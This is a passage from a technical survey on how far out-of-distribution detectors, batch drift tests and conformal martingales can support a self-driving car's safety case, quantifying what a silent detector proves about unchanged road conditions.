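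So a manufacturer could assume in its argument that every change that matters raises at least one score by 3, and claim $d \ge 0.85$, but it would have to defend that assumption. *ATOM* (2020) derives error bounds for a family of unfamiliar distributions under a comparable assumption, that familiar inputs follow a single Gaussian distribution and unfamiliar ones lie almost entirely beyond a certain distance from its centre. A new stop sign that looks much like the old one may satisfy neither assumption.

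*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector with a guaranteed limit on missed changes, even when the changes aren't known in advance. The detector monitors how well the robot does its job. Each attempt gets an error score, for example 0 if a robot arm lifts an object and 1 if it fails, and conditions count as changed if the average score is higher than in training. The detector runs one test for evidence that the average has risen and another for evidence that it has not. If neither finds enough, it reports "unknown". In one experiment, a robot arm trained on 500 mugs, with a failure rate of at most 10%, had to pick up bowls. The detector reported a change after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm.

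The guarantee requires measuring the robot's cost after every attempt. An arm's sensors can detect whether it is holding a mug, and a drone can measure how close it came to an obstacle, but a car that misses a stop sign cannot detect the miss. Rare failures also make the test need many attempts. Conditions can be declared unchanged only if the average cost in operation is below the training cost by a margin that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of attempts. For a training miss rate of 0.002 and a 5% error allowance for the operational sample, the car would need about 375,000 stop signs with known answers and no misses.

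Some quantitative safety models include a detector without a separate estimate of $d$. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, calculate the probability that an unmanned aircraft taxiing by camera stays within 2 metres of the runway's centre line. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. One variable represents whether the current image is an outlier. If it is, the network stops using the image as an indicator of the aircraft's position. The probabilities come from flight-simulator runs in clear and overcast weather between early morning and early afternoon, so the network's inferences from an image that passes as normal depend on how well these runs cover real taxiing.

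Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, feed SafeML's result for each traffic sign into a Bayesian network for a convoy of vehicles. If the smallest of three p-values, one per colour channel, is above 0.01, the network receives the observation "in distribution". An image whose smallest p-value is 0.02 is therefore treated as just as familiar as one whose smallest is 0.9. The variables they describe include SafeML's result but not whether the image is actually unfamiliar, and a detection rate would have to link the two. Magesh and colleagues state the statistical objection, which is that a large p-value is not evidence that nothing has changed, although one near 0 is evidence that something has.

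### How much a silent week is worth

A large p-value alone is not evidence that conditions are unchanged, because changed conditions might have produced one just as often. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on safety cases, recommends the same check for test results, asking whether an unreliable system could also have passed. Herd and colleagues observe that runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint holds, with no quantified confidence in a failure probability. The evidence from a detector's silence can be quantified by comparing how often it stays silent when conditions have changed with how often it does when they haven't.

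Suppose the manufacturer compares each week's road images with the reference images and raises an alarm if the two sets differ too much. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and let $d$ now be the probability of an alarm when conditions have changed. The likelihood ratio of silence is

$$\frac{P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{unchanged})}{P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{changed})} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-d}$$

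To update its belief that conditions still hold, the manufacturer multiplies its prior odds by this ratio. If it starts out 90% sure, those odds are 9 to 1. The rates below are illustrative, with $\alpha$ at 5% throughout.

| Detection rate $d$ | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that conditions hold, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 99.4% |
| 25% | 1.27 | 91.9% |
| 5% | 1 | 90% |

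Silence from a detector that raises an alarm in 5% of weeks whether or not anything has changed adds nothing to the argument. Even a detection rate of 25% barely changes the figure. The manufacturer knows the false-alarm rate $\alpha$, which is 5% in all three rows, but the value of silence depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which the manufacturer doesn't know.

Under the bound of Kläs and colleagues, if testing has shown a miss rate of 0.0015 and the worst case still applies after a change, the probability that conditions have changed must be no more than 0.0005, which is odds of 1,999 to 1 against a change. If the odds start at 9 to 1, silence must have a likelihood ratio of about 222 to raise them that far, which requires a detection rate of 99.6%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 700 representative changes, all of them detected. These would have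 to be 700 separate occasions, such as a border crossing or a new sign design, because thousands of images from one occasion show only how the detector responds to that occasion.

The required detection rate falls sharply if the manufacturer can limit the harm in some other way. Suppose it could show that the model would still miss no more than 1% of signs after any plausible change. Then a 5% probability of changed conditions would be tolerable, and a detection rate of 55% would be enough. It may be easier to show that the model still performs well after a change than to show that the detector would detect the change.

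Silent weeks are not independent tests, because a detector that misses a redesigned sign in the first week will miss it in every later week for the same reason. If they were independent, 52 silent weeks at a detection rate of 25% would multiply the odds that conditions still hold by more than 200,000. Suppose instead that a quarter of all possible changes always trigger an alarm, and the other three quarters trigger one no more often than normal conditions do. One silent week rules out the first quarter but doesn't help distinguish the rest from normal conditions, so the likelihood ratio is $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$. After 52 silent weeks it is still 1.33, and the manufacturer is still 92.3% sure that its validation conditions hold.

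A year with no alarms would be suspicious. If a working detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, it should raise two or three a year when nothing is wrong, and the chance of it raising none is about 7%. A crashed detector would never raise any. If the manufacturer initially put the chance of a dead detector at 1%, a year without alarms should raise that to about 13%, ignoring the possibility that conditions changed. A few false alarms with recorded explanations would be better evidence than no alarms.

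### Arguing from ignorance

To argue from ignorance is to conclude that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, list this among 33 fallacies that can weaken a safety case. Their example is an argument that developers have found all credible hazards because there is no evidence of others, with no mention of any search for them. They make an exception for arguments that cite "a sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence" that found nothing.

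Arguments from the absence of evidence are common and often sound. Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, gives the example of a traveller who concludes that a train doesn't stop in York because York isn't in the timetable. The timetable would almost certainly list York if the train stopped there, so the likelihood ratio is very large. Cummings also mentions health officials' often repeated claim that there is no evidence that beef is unsafe. How strongly that claim supports safety depends on whether anyone had carried out a test that could have found the danger.

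Even trained readers can disagree about whether a passage argues from ignorance. Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers check the safety case for a radioactive-waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation expected to stay stable for at least ten million years. One reviewer marked a passage as arguing from ignorance and the other did not, but they later agreed that the reasoning was sound.

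For a detector, we can quantify "sufficiently exhaustive" if the claim is about a specific type of change. The aircraft-landing detector from the previous section flagged 99.8% of images with light random noise, but it flagged images with medium frosted blur hardly more often than ordinary ones. One image passing without an alarm is therefore strong evidence against light noise, with a likelihood ratio of about 400, but essentially no evidence against frosted blur, where the ratio is about 1.

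The absence of an alarm is evidence against a particular change if tests have shown that this change nearly always triggers the alarm and the log shows that the detector was working at the time. The GPS check meets both conditions for border crossings. If it is silent all year and false alarms are negligible, the chance that the car has left Germany shrinks a hundredfold. Its silence does not help rule out other changes. If the manufacturer was 90% sure at the start that conditions would hold, and half of its doubt was about border crossings, it ends up 94.7% sure.

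*Assurance 2.0* addresses a similar weakness in test evidence by replacing "Passed N tests" with the more exact claim "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". The manufacturer can do the same with its log, replacing "The detector raised no alarm" with "the GPS check ran on every journey, detects 99% of border crossings and found none". For the image detector, the exact claim is "it ran on every journey and raised no alarm, but its detection rate for redesigned signs is unknown".

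## Inputs that resemble the training data

The manufacturer could try to use published tests on near-distribution inputs to estimate how often its image detector would catch a redesigned stop sign. These inputs come from outside the reference data but closely resemble it, such as an unseen class that looks like a known one. A redesigned sign is probably of this kind, because an authority that changes its stop sign will still want drivers to recognise it. Detectors do much worse on such inputs than on clearly different ones, partly because of how developers train the underlying model.

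### Features that leave out the difference

Many detectors use a classifier's inner features or its outputs, and training shapes both. A network learns whatever features help it separate the known classes, and training doesn't reward it for learning any others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has only learned to tell cars from trucks. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the model will confidently classify it as a truck.

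A similar experiment used a small network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A bad result like this could come from the features or from the way the score uses them. To tell which, Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a second, linear classifier on their features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not do this without examples of the change in advance. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the familiar images from those in ImageNet-OOD, which come from similar-looking classes outside the 1,000. With DINOv2, the largest model they tried, which had learned from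 internet-scale data, more than 5% error remained (measured as 1 minus the AUROC). They call this error irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

The rest of the error came mostly from features that were irrelevant to the change. A Mahalanobis distance uses every direction, but only a few directions separate a given new class from the old ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at catching textures and nature photographs, so developers would need to know which change was coming to choose the right directions.

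Scores that use the model's outputs have a different problem, because they measure uncertainty about which label to give. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the model is unsure about them even though they are familiar. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when they compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD. Conversely, the models were as confident about striped textures as about familiar images.

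Developers can also show the model some unfamiliar examples during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "unfamiliar" class of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a model to be unsure about a large set of outliers. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes fell by more than 10%. The car could similarly catch more new signs but miss more ordinary ones in bad weather.

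### Reading the overlap

Suppose a detector's scores on familiar images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the scores on unfamiliar images follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean, the detection rate is the share of that second curve above 1.645.

| Distance between the means | Detection at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
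|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 0.998 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.983 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.921 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.760 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.638 |

The detection rate falls much faster than the AUROC. Even at an AUROC of 0.92, the detector here misses more than a third of the unfamiliar images, and at 0.76 it misses three quarters.

Averaging detector scores over several images can help distinguish training conditions from new ones. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, trained a street-scene model on synthetic images of dawn and tested it on other seasons, weather and times of day. Their detector scores each image by how well a second network can rebuild it, with higher scores for better matches. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 decibels, and most of the others between 13 and 20, so single images scoring between 18 and 20 were ambiguous. When they averaged the scores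 over 50 consecutive frames, or ten seconds of driving, the two groups no longer overlapped. This works for fog or night, which affect every frame, but it would do little to detect a new sign that the car passes in two seconds.

### Why a better density model may not help

A generative model estimates how probable each image is, so developers don't need to train it to separate classes. In the comparison described earlier, such a model scored handwritten digits as more normal than the clothing images it was trained on. This failure doesn't necessarily mean the model was poor, because Li and colleagues show that a better generative model can be a worse detector.

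The bell curves from the third row of the table can also describe the inputs themselves, with familiar inputs centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs gives low density to values far from 0 in either direction. At 5% false alarms it flags everything above 1.96 or below −1.96, and catches 52% of the unfamiliar inputs. A detector that flags only high values catches 64% at the same false-alarm rate, because half of the perfect model's false alarms are on low values, where there are almost no unfamiliar inputs. But choosing the better detector requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie. If they centred on −2 instead, the detector that flags only high values would catch about one in ten thousand.

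Foreign inputs can look more probable than familiar ones. If they cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they fall where the familiar density is highest. A perfect density model then has an AUROC of about 0.06, so it nearly always ranks a foreign input as more normal than a familiar one.

On real images, too, a model that fits the training data better can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class in a network's ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened the fit in steps, and detection improved at every step. They also trained generative models of various sizes on photographs of faces. The models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting pictures of animals and vehicles.

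### What the benchmarks found

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods on common test sets, divided into near and far. With ImageNet-1k as the familiar data, the near sets were SSB-hard, which has 980 other classes from the larger ImageNet-21k collection, and NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images. The far sets were nature photographs (iNaturalist), textures and the varied OpenImage-O collection. Plain softmax confidence on a standard network (ResNet-50) had an average AUROC of 0.760 on the near sets and 0.852 on the far sets. The best near result was 0.822, by a method that scored 0.961 on the far sets.

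The team had sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors, so a gap between the two groups was guaranteed. For CIFAR-100, a set of small images, they sorted the test sets by content instead, and softmax confidence did slightly better on the near sets (0.803) than on the far ones (0.778). Human judgments of similarity are therefore only a rough guide to how hard a change will be for a particular detector to catch.

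Later models have much better scores on the ImageNet sets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, and introduced a harder test set built from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 labels. Annotators checked these using reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar classes. They kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

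| Unfamiliar images | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Missed at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (from iNaturalist) | far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | not included | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The gap has narrowed on the near sets of 2023 but is still large on the new one, Fi-ImageNet-1k. The best of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested missed 64.4% of its images, and the worst missed 80.2%. The set has only 655 images, so the uncertainty is at most about 4 percentage points either way. These images had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are probably close to the hardest case. A manufacturer shouldn't assume that a new stop sign would be this difficult to detect, but it has no figure showing that the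 sign would be easier.

Even these figures are optimistic, because each row uses whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that set, while a manufacturer has to choose its detector before it knows what will change. The best detector for plants was different from the best one for NINCO.

### Detectors that know the names of other things

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions, offer another approach. They can measure how well an image matches any phrase, so developers can give them names for unfamiliar things as well as for the known classes. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

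$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x,c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,c) + \sum_{m} a(x,m)}$$

Here $a(x,c)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and the known class name $c$, and $m$ runs over the names of other things. A low score triggers the alarm.

The results depend mostly on the list of other names. Rozumnyi and colleagues first used 5,000 dictionary words that were unlike any of the 1,000 classes, and the best of eight models missed 68.9% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. They then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each class, which gave about 19,600 names. With these, the miss rate fell to 51.3%, and adding the dictionary words barely changed it. When they instead supplied the correct names of the 655 images, the miss rate fell to 6.0%.

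That last figure shows that the model can tell a Denison barb from an electric ray if told to look for Denison barbs. Whether standard detectors lack the necessary information, as Li and colleagues claim, therefore depends on the model's training data. Their objection is strong against a detector based on a classifier trained only on the familiar classes, which is their main target, but weaker against a model already trained on a wide range of images.

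Not every detector of this type does well on the older sets either. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a method that missed 60.9% of NINCO and 18.2% of textures, so the gap between its performance on near and far inputs remains large.

With large models, the "unfamiliar" classes may have been in the pretraining data, which the models learned from before developers adapted them to the task. For SSB-hard they clearly were, since its classes come from ImageNet-21k and EVA02-L trained on ImageNet-21k labels. Models pretrained on web images may have been trained on images of almost any class. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) avoids the problem by training all 56 of its networks on ImageNet alone. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the only classifier with no extra training data performed worst, at 80.2%, but it was also the smallest.

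This overlap makes the benchmarks look easier than they should, but it isn't always a fault in a real detector. French stop signs and snowy streets probably appear in web-scale training data, and it helps if the car's detector can use that knowledge. A sign that the authorities design three years from now cannot appear there, and nobody can add its description to a list of names today. For such changes, results from models that never saw the test classes are the better guide.

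### What theory allows

The theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper by Fang and colleagues, explain part of this difficulty. They ask whether an algorithm that learns only from familiar data can get ever closer to the best possible detector as the data grow, whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive later. The error to minimise is a weighted average, where $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs in operation:

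$$R_\pi = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}} + \pi\,R_{\text{out}}$$

$R_{\text{in}}$ is the error on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ the error on unfamiliar ones. Learning can only succeed if

$$\min R_\pi = (1-\pi)\min R_{\text{in}} + \pi\min R_{\text{out}}$$

In words, a single detector must do as well on both kinds of input together as two specialised detectors would do separately.

This condition fails when the two distributions overlap. For the earlier bell curves with means 0 and 2, the right-hand side is zero, because a detector that never raises an alarm makes no errors on familiar inputs and one that always raises an alarm makes none on unfamiliar inputs. But any single threshold makes some errors. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the best threshold is 1.0 and the error rate is 16%.

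The best threshold also depends on $\pi$. If only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the threshold rises to 3.3, and the best detector then catches only about 10% of them. Familiar data contain no information about $\pi$. The manufacturer avoids having to assume a value for $\pi$ when it fixes a false-alarm rate of 5%, but then it cannot also choose the detection rate.

A similar theorem covers the AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\pi$. If unfamiliar inputs may lie either above or below the familiar ones, an algorithm should treat high values as strange in the first case and low values in the second. It cannot determine which case applies from familiar inputs alone.

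Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, the theory guarantees learning for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee probably has little practical value. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* turns several of the negative results into positive ones by accepting a weaker guarantee, in which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. Perfect detection remains impossible where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

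Learning is still possible in some cases. With a limited number of possible familiar distributions, it works exactly when a single detector can be close to the best for all the unfamiliar distributions under consideration. According to the paper, this is realistic when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. A manufacturer could therefore list the changes it wants to detect and check that one detector handles them all. Border crossings into a snowy landscape might pass this check, but a slightly different red octagon probably would not.

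If only the features of the images overlap, and not the images themselves, a model with other features might separate them, as happened in the experiment with the correct names. The new stop sign is such a case, so the theorems don't prove that it is undetectable.

### Whether near inputs are harmless

A manufacturer might reply that missed alarms on near inputs don't matter. If the new sign is so similar to the old one that the detector can't tell them apart, the model will presumably recognise it as a stop sign.

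A model computes its answer from an image's features, so if a new input passes a feature-based detector because its features match those of familiar images, it gets the same answer as those images. That is harmless if the answer is also correct for the new input. For example, if a new design of stop sign has the same features as the old one, the car stops. But if it has the features of a red advertising board, which is also familiar, the detector raises no alarm and the car drives into the junction.

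The defence fails for classes that the model doesn't know. A classifier with 1,000 labels must assign one of them to an image of a Denison barb, and none is correct. Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k that passes without an alarm is therefore misclassified, though many of these errors would be harmless in a photo album.

When the classes stay the same and only the appearance changes, the model can still be right, but it may make more errors as inputs move away from the training data. Sämann and Gross tested this on their street scenes. The model segmented scenes far worse in unfamiliar conditions than at dawn, the condition it was trained on. Within each group, however, an image's distance from the training data was a poor predictor of segmentation quality. Dawn images that the second network rebuilt better had only very slightly better segmentations, and in the unfamiliar conditions the images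 that looked closest to dawn had the worst results. These results come from one model on synthetic data, but they suggest that a low score is not a reliable sign of a low error rate. Similarly, frosted blur in the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues made errors more frequent but hardly changed the alarm rate.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues added corrupted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of the 1,000 known classes to the familiar images. Classification accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% on the combined set. Softmax confidence also separated this set from similar but unknown classes less well, with AUROC falling from 0.76 to 0.61. Altered pictures of known classes and pictures of unknown classes received similar scores, although the model could classify only the known classes correctly.

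The defence is therefore a claim about the model's error rate on changed inputs, and the manufacturer needs labelled images of those inputs to support that claim. The manufacturer can photograph French stop signs and count how many the model misses. For a sign that doesn't exist yet, it could test a range of invented designs, which would show how quickly the error rate rises but not which design the authorities will choose.

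### What one silent image is worth

The benchmark figures convert directly into likelihood ratios of silence, because they all use a false-alarm rate of 5%. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L with its best detector missed 65.0% of the unfamiliar images, so the ratio is

$$\frac{1-0.05}{0.65} \approx 1.46$$

If the manufacturer was 90% sure that an image was familiar rather than one of these, the lack of an alarm raises that to 92.9%. With the vision-language model and the language model's list of names, the ratio is about 1.9 and the manufacturer would be 94.3% sure. The ratio is 5.6 for NINCO and 79 for plants, where the manufacturer would be 99.9% sure.

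Counting alarms across the whole fleet doesn't easily make up for this. Suppose a new sign design appears in 1% of images and triggers an alarm 35% of the time, the same rate as images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The overall alarm rate would rise from 5% to 5.3%. That increase is within the calibration error of a detector whose threshold was set on 9,999 images, so the operator would have no reason to suspect a new sign.

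## Familiar inputs in changed proportions

A redesigned stop sign is a new kind of image, but the miss rate can also exceed its limit when the manufacturer has already tested every kind of image on the road. The stationarity assumption is about how often each kind of image occurs, while an OOD detector scores one image at a time.

### More rain at night

Take an invented example. In the validation set, 99% of the stop signs appear in ordinary scenes, where the model misses 0.1% of them. The other 1% appear in rain at night, where it misses 5%. The overall miss rate is

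$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.00149$$

which is below the limit of 0.002. If night rain later makes up 10% of encounters, the rate is 0.0059, nearly three times the limit. It passes 0.002 once the share of night rain passes about 2%.

An alarm on a single night-rain image would be false, so the manufacturer could instead count alarms across the fleet. For example, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate might flag 20% of night-rain images and slightly under 5% of ordinary ones. If night rain doubled from 1% to 2% of images, the overall alarm rate would rise from 5% to 5.15%. Detecting that rise with 80% probability, with a 5% chance of reporting a rise when there is none, would take about 130,000 images.

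Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, trained a model to find tumour cells in lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Its accuracy was 0.860 overall but ranged from 0.759 to 0.926 across hospitals. The model would be much less accurate than in validation at a clinic whose slides resembled those from the lowest-scoring hospital, although no single slide would look unusual. Koch and colleagues therefore consider OOD detection unsuitable for such shifts.

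### Counting scenes of a known type

A car has a clock and a rain sensor, so the manufacturer can count night-rain scenes directly. It expects 10 of every 1,000 stop signs to appear in night rain. If it raises an alarm at 16 or more, the false-alarm rate is just under 5%, and the alarm detects a rise to 2% about 84% of the time. So even with the scene type known, detecting the rise that breaks the limit takes roughly 1,000 inputs. A rise to 10% takes far fewer, since an alarm at two or more night-rain scenes among 30 detects it about 82% of the time.

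These figures assume independent scenes, which a thousand signs from one wet evening would not be.

Counting also gives the manufacturer better evidence than the absence of an alarm. If 10 of the 1,000 scenes were in night rain, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1.7%. At that share the miss rate would be 0.00183, which is still under the limit, provided the miss rate within each kind of scene has not changed. This calculation is the reweighting that Herd and colleagues propose, with an allowance for uncertainty in the weights.

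It is hard to know which scenes to count. Koch and colleagues point out that the attributes that matter are often unmeasured or unidentified. For example, the manufacturer may not count scenes with a low sun behind the sign because it never noticed that the model does badly on them.

### Comparing batches of images

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of reference images and a batch of recent ones could have come from the same distribution, without using the scene type. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. Each image is first reduced to a few numbers, such as the classifier's softmax outputs, because tests on raw pixels work badly. A standard test then compares the two batches on each number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, plots the share of values below each level for both batches and measures the largest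 gap between the two curves. Ten outputs require ten tests, so each must meet a threshold ten times stricter to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

Another option is to train a second classifier to tell recent images from reference images and test it on images held back from training. If it does clearly better than chance, the two batches differ.

Rabanser and colleagues tested small pictures of digits and objects, with changes such as added noise or a missing class, and got the best results from the original classifier's outputs. Koch and colleagues found nearly the opposite on medical images. They compared a collection of 130,576 retinal photographs, from which a model grades diabetic eye disease, with one subgroup at a time. Tests on the model's outputs were the least reliable overall. A classifier trained to recognise the change did best, ahead of a kernel test, which compares average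 similarities within and between the two sets of images.

| Change | Test | 30 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only lower-quality photographs | trained classifier | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Only lower-quality photographs | kernel test | 5% | 22% | 94% |
| Only female patients | trained classifier | 28% | 78% | 100% |
| Only female patients | kernel test | 7% | 6% | 18% |

The percentages are detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. They overstate how quickly the classifier would detect a change in operation, because it had already trained on tens of thousands of images, including many from the changed population, which a manufacturer would first have to collect. With 1% of the training data, it still detected the quality change 72% of the time from 100 images. The changes were also far larger than a rise in night rain from 1% to 2%, since every image in the second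 batch came from the subgroup.

Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, show that a model's outputs can be a poor basis for detecting changes in its inputs. They trained a network to recognise squares, ellipses and hearts in simple drawings, then changed the size or position of the shapes. The network had classified the original drawings perfectly. They could never detect the changes from its chosen labels, however many drawings they compared, and could detect them from its softmax outputs only in some cases with large samples.

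The manufacturer can measure the detection rate $d$ for mixtures of known kinds, but not for changes it has never seen. It draws many batches from its own validation images, with night rain at 2% instead of 1%, and counts how often the test raises an alarm. If $d$ is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, one batch without an alarm gives a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favor of night rain not having doubled. A manufacturer that was 90% sure of this beforehand would then be 97.7% sure, but it would be no surer about low suns.

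### Chest X-rays from a working hospital

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried batch tests on 239,235 chest X-rays that a three-site hospital system in Ontario took between 2016 and 2020. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, radiologists could easily see the change in the X-rays, because a previously uncommon pattern quickly became common and patients with other diseases stayed away.

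The kernel test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, using features from a separate network combined with the diagnostic model's outputs. It detected both the start of the pandemic and the end of the first wave, but with a delay, some of which is unavoidable because a 30-day window must first fill with new images. The diagnostic model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, stayed roughly stable throughout, so the test had detected a real change that did little harm by that measure.

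Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients. They replaced part of a batch with images from one group and watched for a p-value below 0.05. With 4,000 images per batch, they had to replace 40% with images of men, which would raise the share of men from 50% to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. For patients aged 18 to 35, replacing 5% was enough, which raises their share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, it took 30%, which raises their share from 62% to about 73%. Kore and colleagues could not explain these differences. A small clinic may take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

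A manufacturer cannot apply these sample sizes to stop signs, but sensitivity will probably vary between groups there too. The same test on the same images can be sensitive to one group and nearly useless for another, and a manufacturer can only find out which by running an experiment for each group.

### Betting against a stream

Testing in batches means either waiting for a large sample or settling for a small one. False alarms also accumulate when the test runs every week. A conformal test martingale avoids both problems by updating its evidence after every input.

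The monitor scores each input with a fixed function and computes a conformal p-value, which is the rank of the new score among the earlier ones, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 euro and bets at fair odds against the p-values behaving this way. While the inputs remain exchangeable, the gambler's expected capital never grows, and an alarm set at 20 euros has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however long the monitor runs.

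Suppose the score ranks every night-rain scene among the strangest 1%. The gambler doubles the capital whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less and otherwise loses about 1% of it. If night rain makes up 1% of scenes, the game is fair. At 2%, the capital grows by about 0.4% per stop sign on average and reaches 20 euros after roughly 770 signs. No other bet or score would make the capital grow faster in the long run, because only the share of night rain has changed.

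That calculation assumes that the game began at the moment of change. Before it, this gambler loses about 0.3% per sign, so after 10,000 ordinary signs the capital is practically nothing and takes about 8,000 changed signs to recover. Monitors for long use therefore put in a new euro at every step:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1}) \times b_t$$

Here $M_t$ is the total capital after input $t$ and $b_t$ is the factor by which the bet multiplies it. The guarantee becomes weaker, because raising an alarm at $M_t \ge c$ ensures an average of at least $c$ inputs before a false alarm but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one. A fleet that passes 1,000 stop signs a day and tolerates one false alarm a year needs $c = 365{,}000$. It would detect the doubling of night rain after at most about 3,300 signs on average, or a little over three days.

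Measured detection delays vary widely. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, rebuilt a published monitor based on conformal martingales and ran it on artificial streams of 20,000 inputs with a sudden change halfway. The monitor detected a clear change in the inputs after 55 to 103 samples. It missed three of five subtle changes in the rule linking inputs to answers, and took 821 and 5,506 samples to detect the other two, even though it had the correct answers. It also raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold he tried. Oda's own monitor, which compares windows of data, detected every change but took 500 to 1,650 samples. These results come from one author testing his own version of a rival method, though he does report where the rival is faster.

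Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend for the car. Rain comes in spells and night comes every evening, so the order of images carries information even in a year whose overall mix matches the validation set. The gambler may therefore win in the first wet week of autumn. To avoid this, the manufacturer would have to spread its sample over places and seasons, which would make the test somewhat slower.

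### Changes that no bet can find

The gambler sees only the p-values, which depend only on the scores. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) found that the data can change drastically while the p-values stay perfectly uniform.

His example uses pairs of numbers, $x$ and $y$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with a correlation of 0.5. The best prediction of $y$ is then $x/2$. The score is the probability density of $y$ given $x$, so it depends only on how far $y$ lies from $x/2$. If the mean of $x$ jumps to 20 and that of $y$ to 10, the old and new data form two separate clusters, but $y - x/2$ varies exactly as before. In a simulation with 10,000 pairs on each side of this jump, the gambler won nothing. When both means moved only to 2, which shifts $y - x/2$ by 1, the gambler's capital passed $10^{255}$.

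In this case the missed change does not harm the predictions. Intervals built from the same score still contain $y$ as often as guaranteed and are no wider than before. Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that the martingale tests only for changes that disturb those predictions.

That comfort doesn't extend to a score computed from images alone. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, published in October, gives a general result. Let $A$ be the score, $P$ the old distribution and $Q$ the new one. If the inputs are independent and

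$$P(A(X) \le a) = Q(A(X) \le a) \quad \text{for every } a$$

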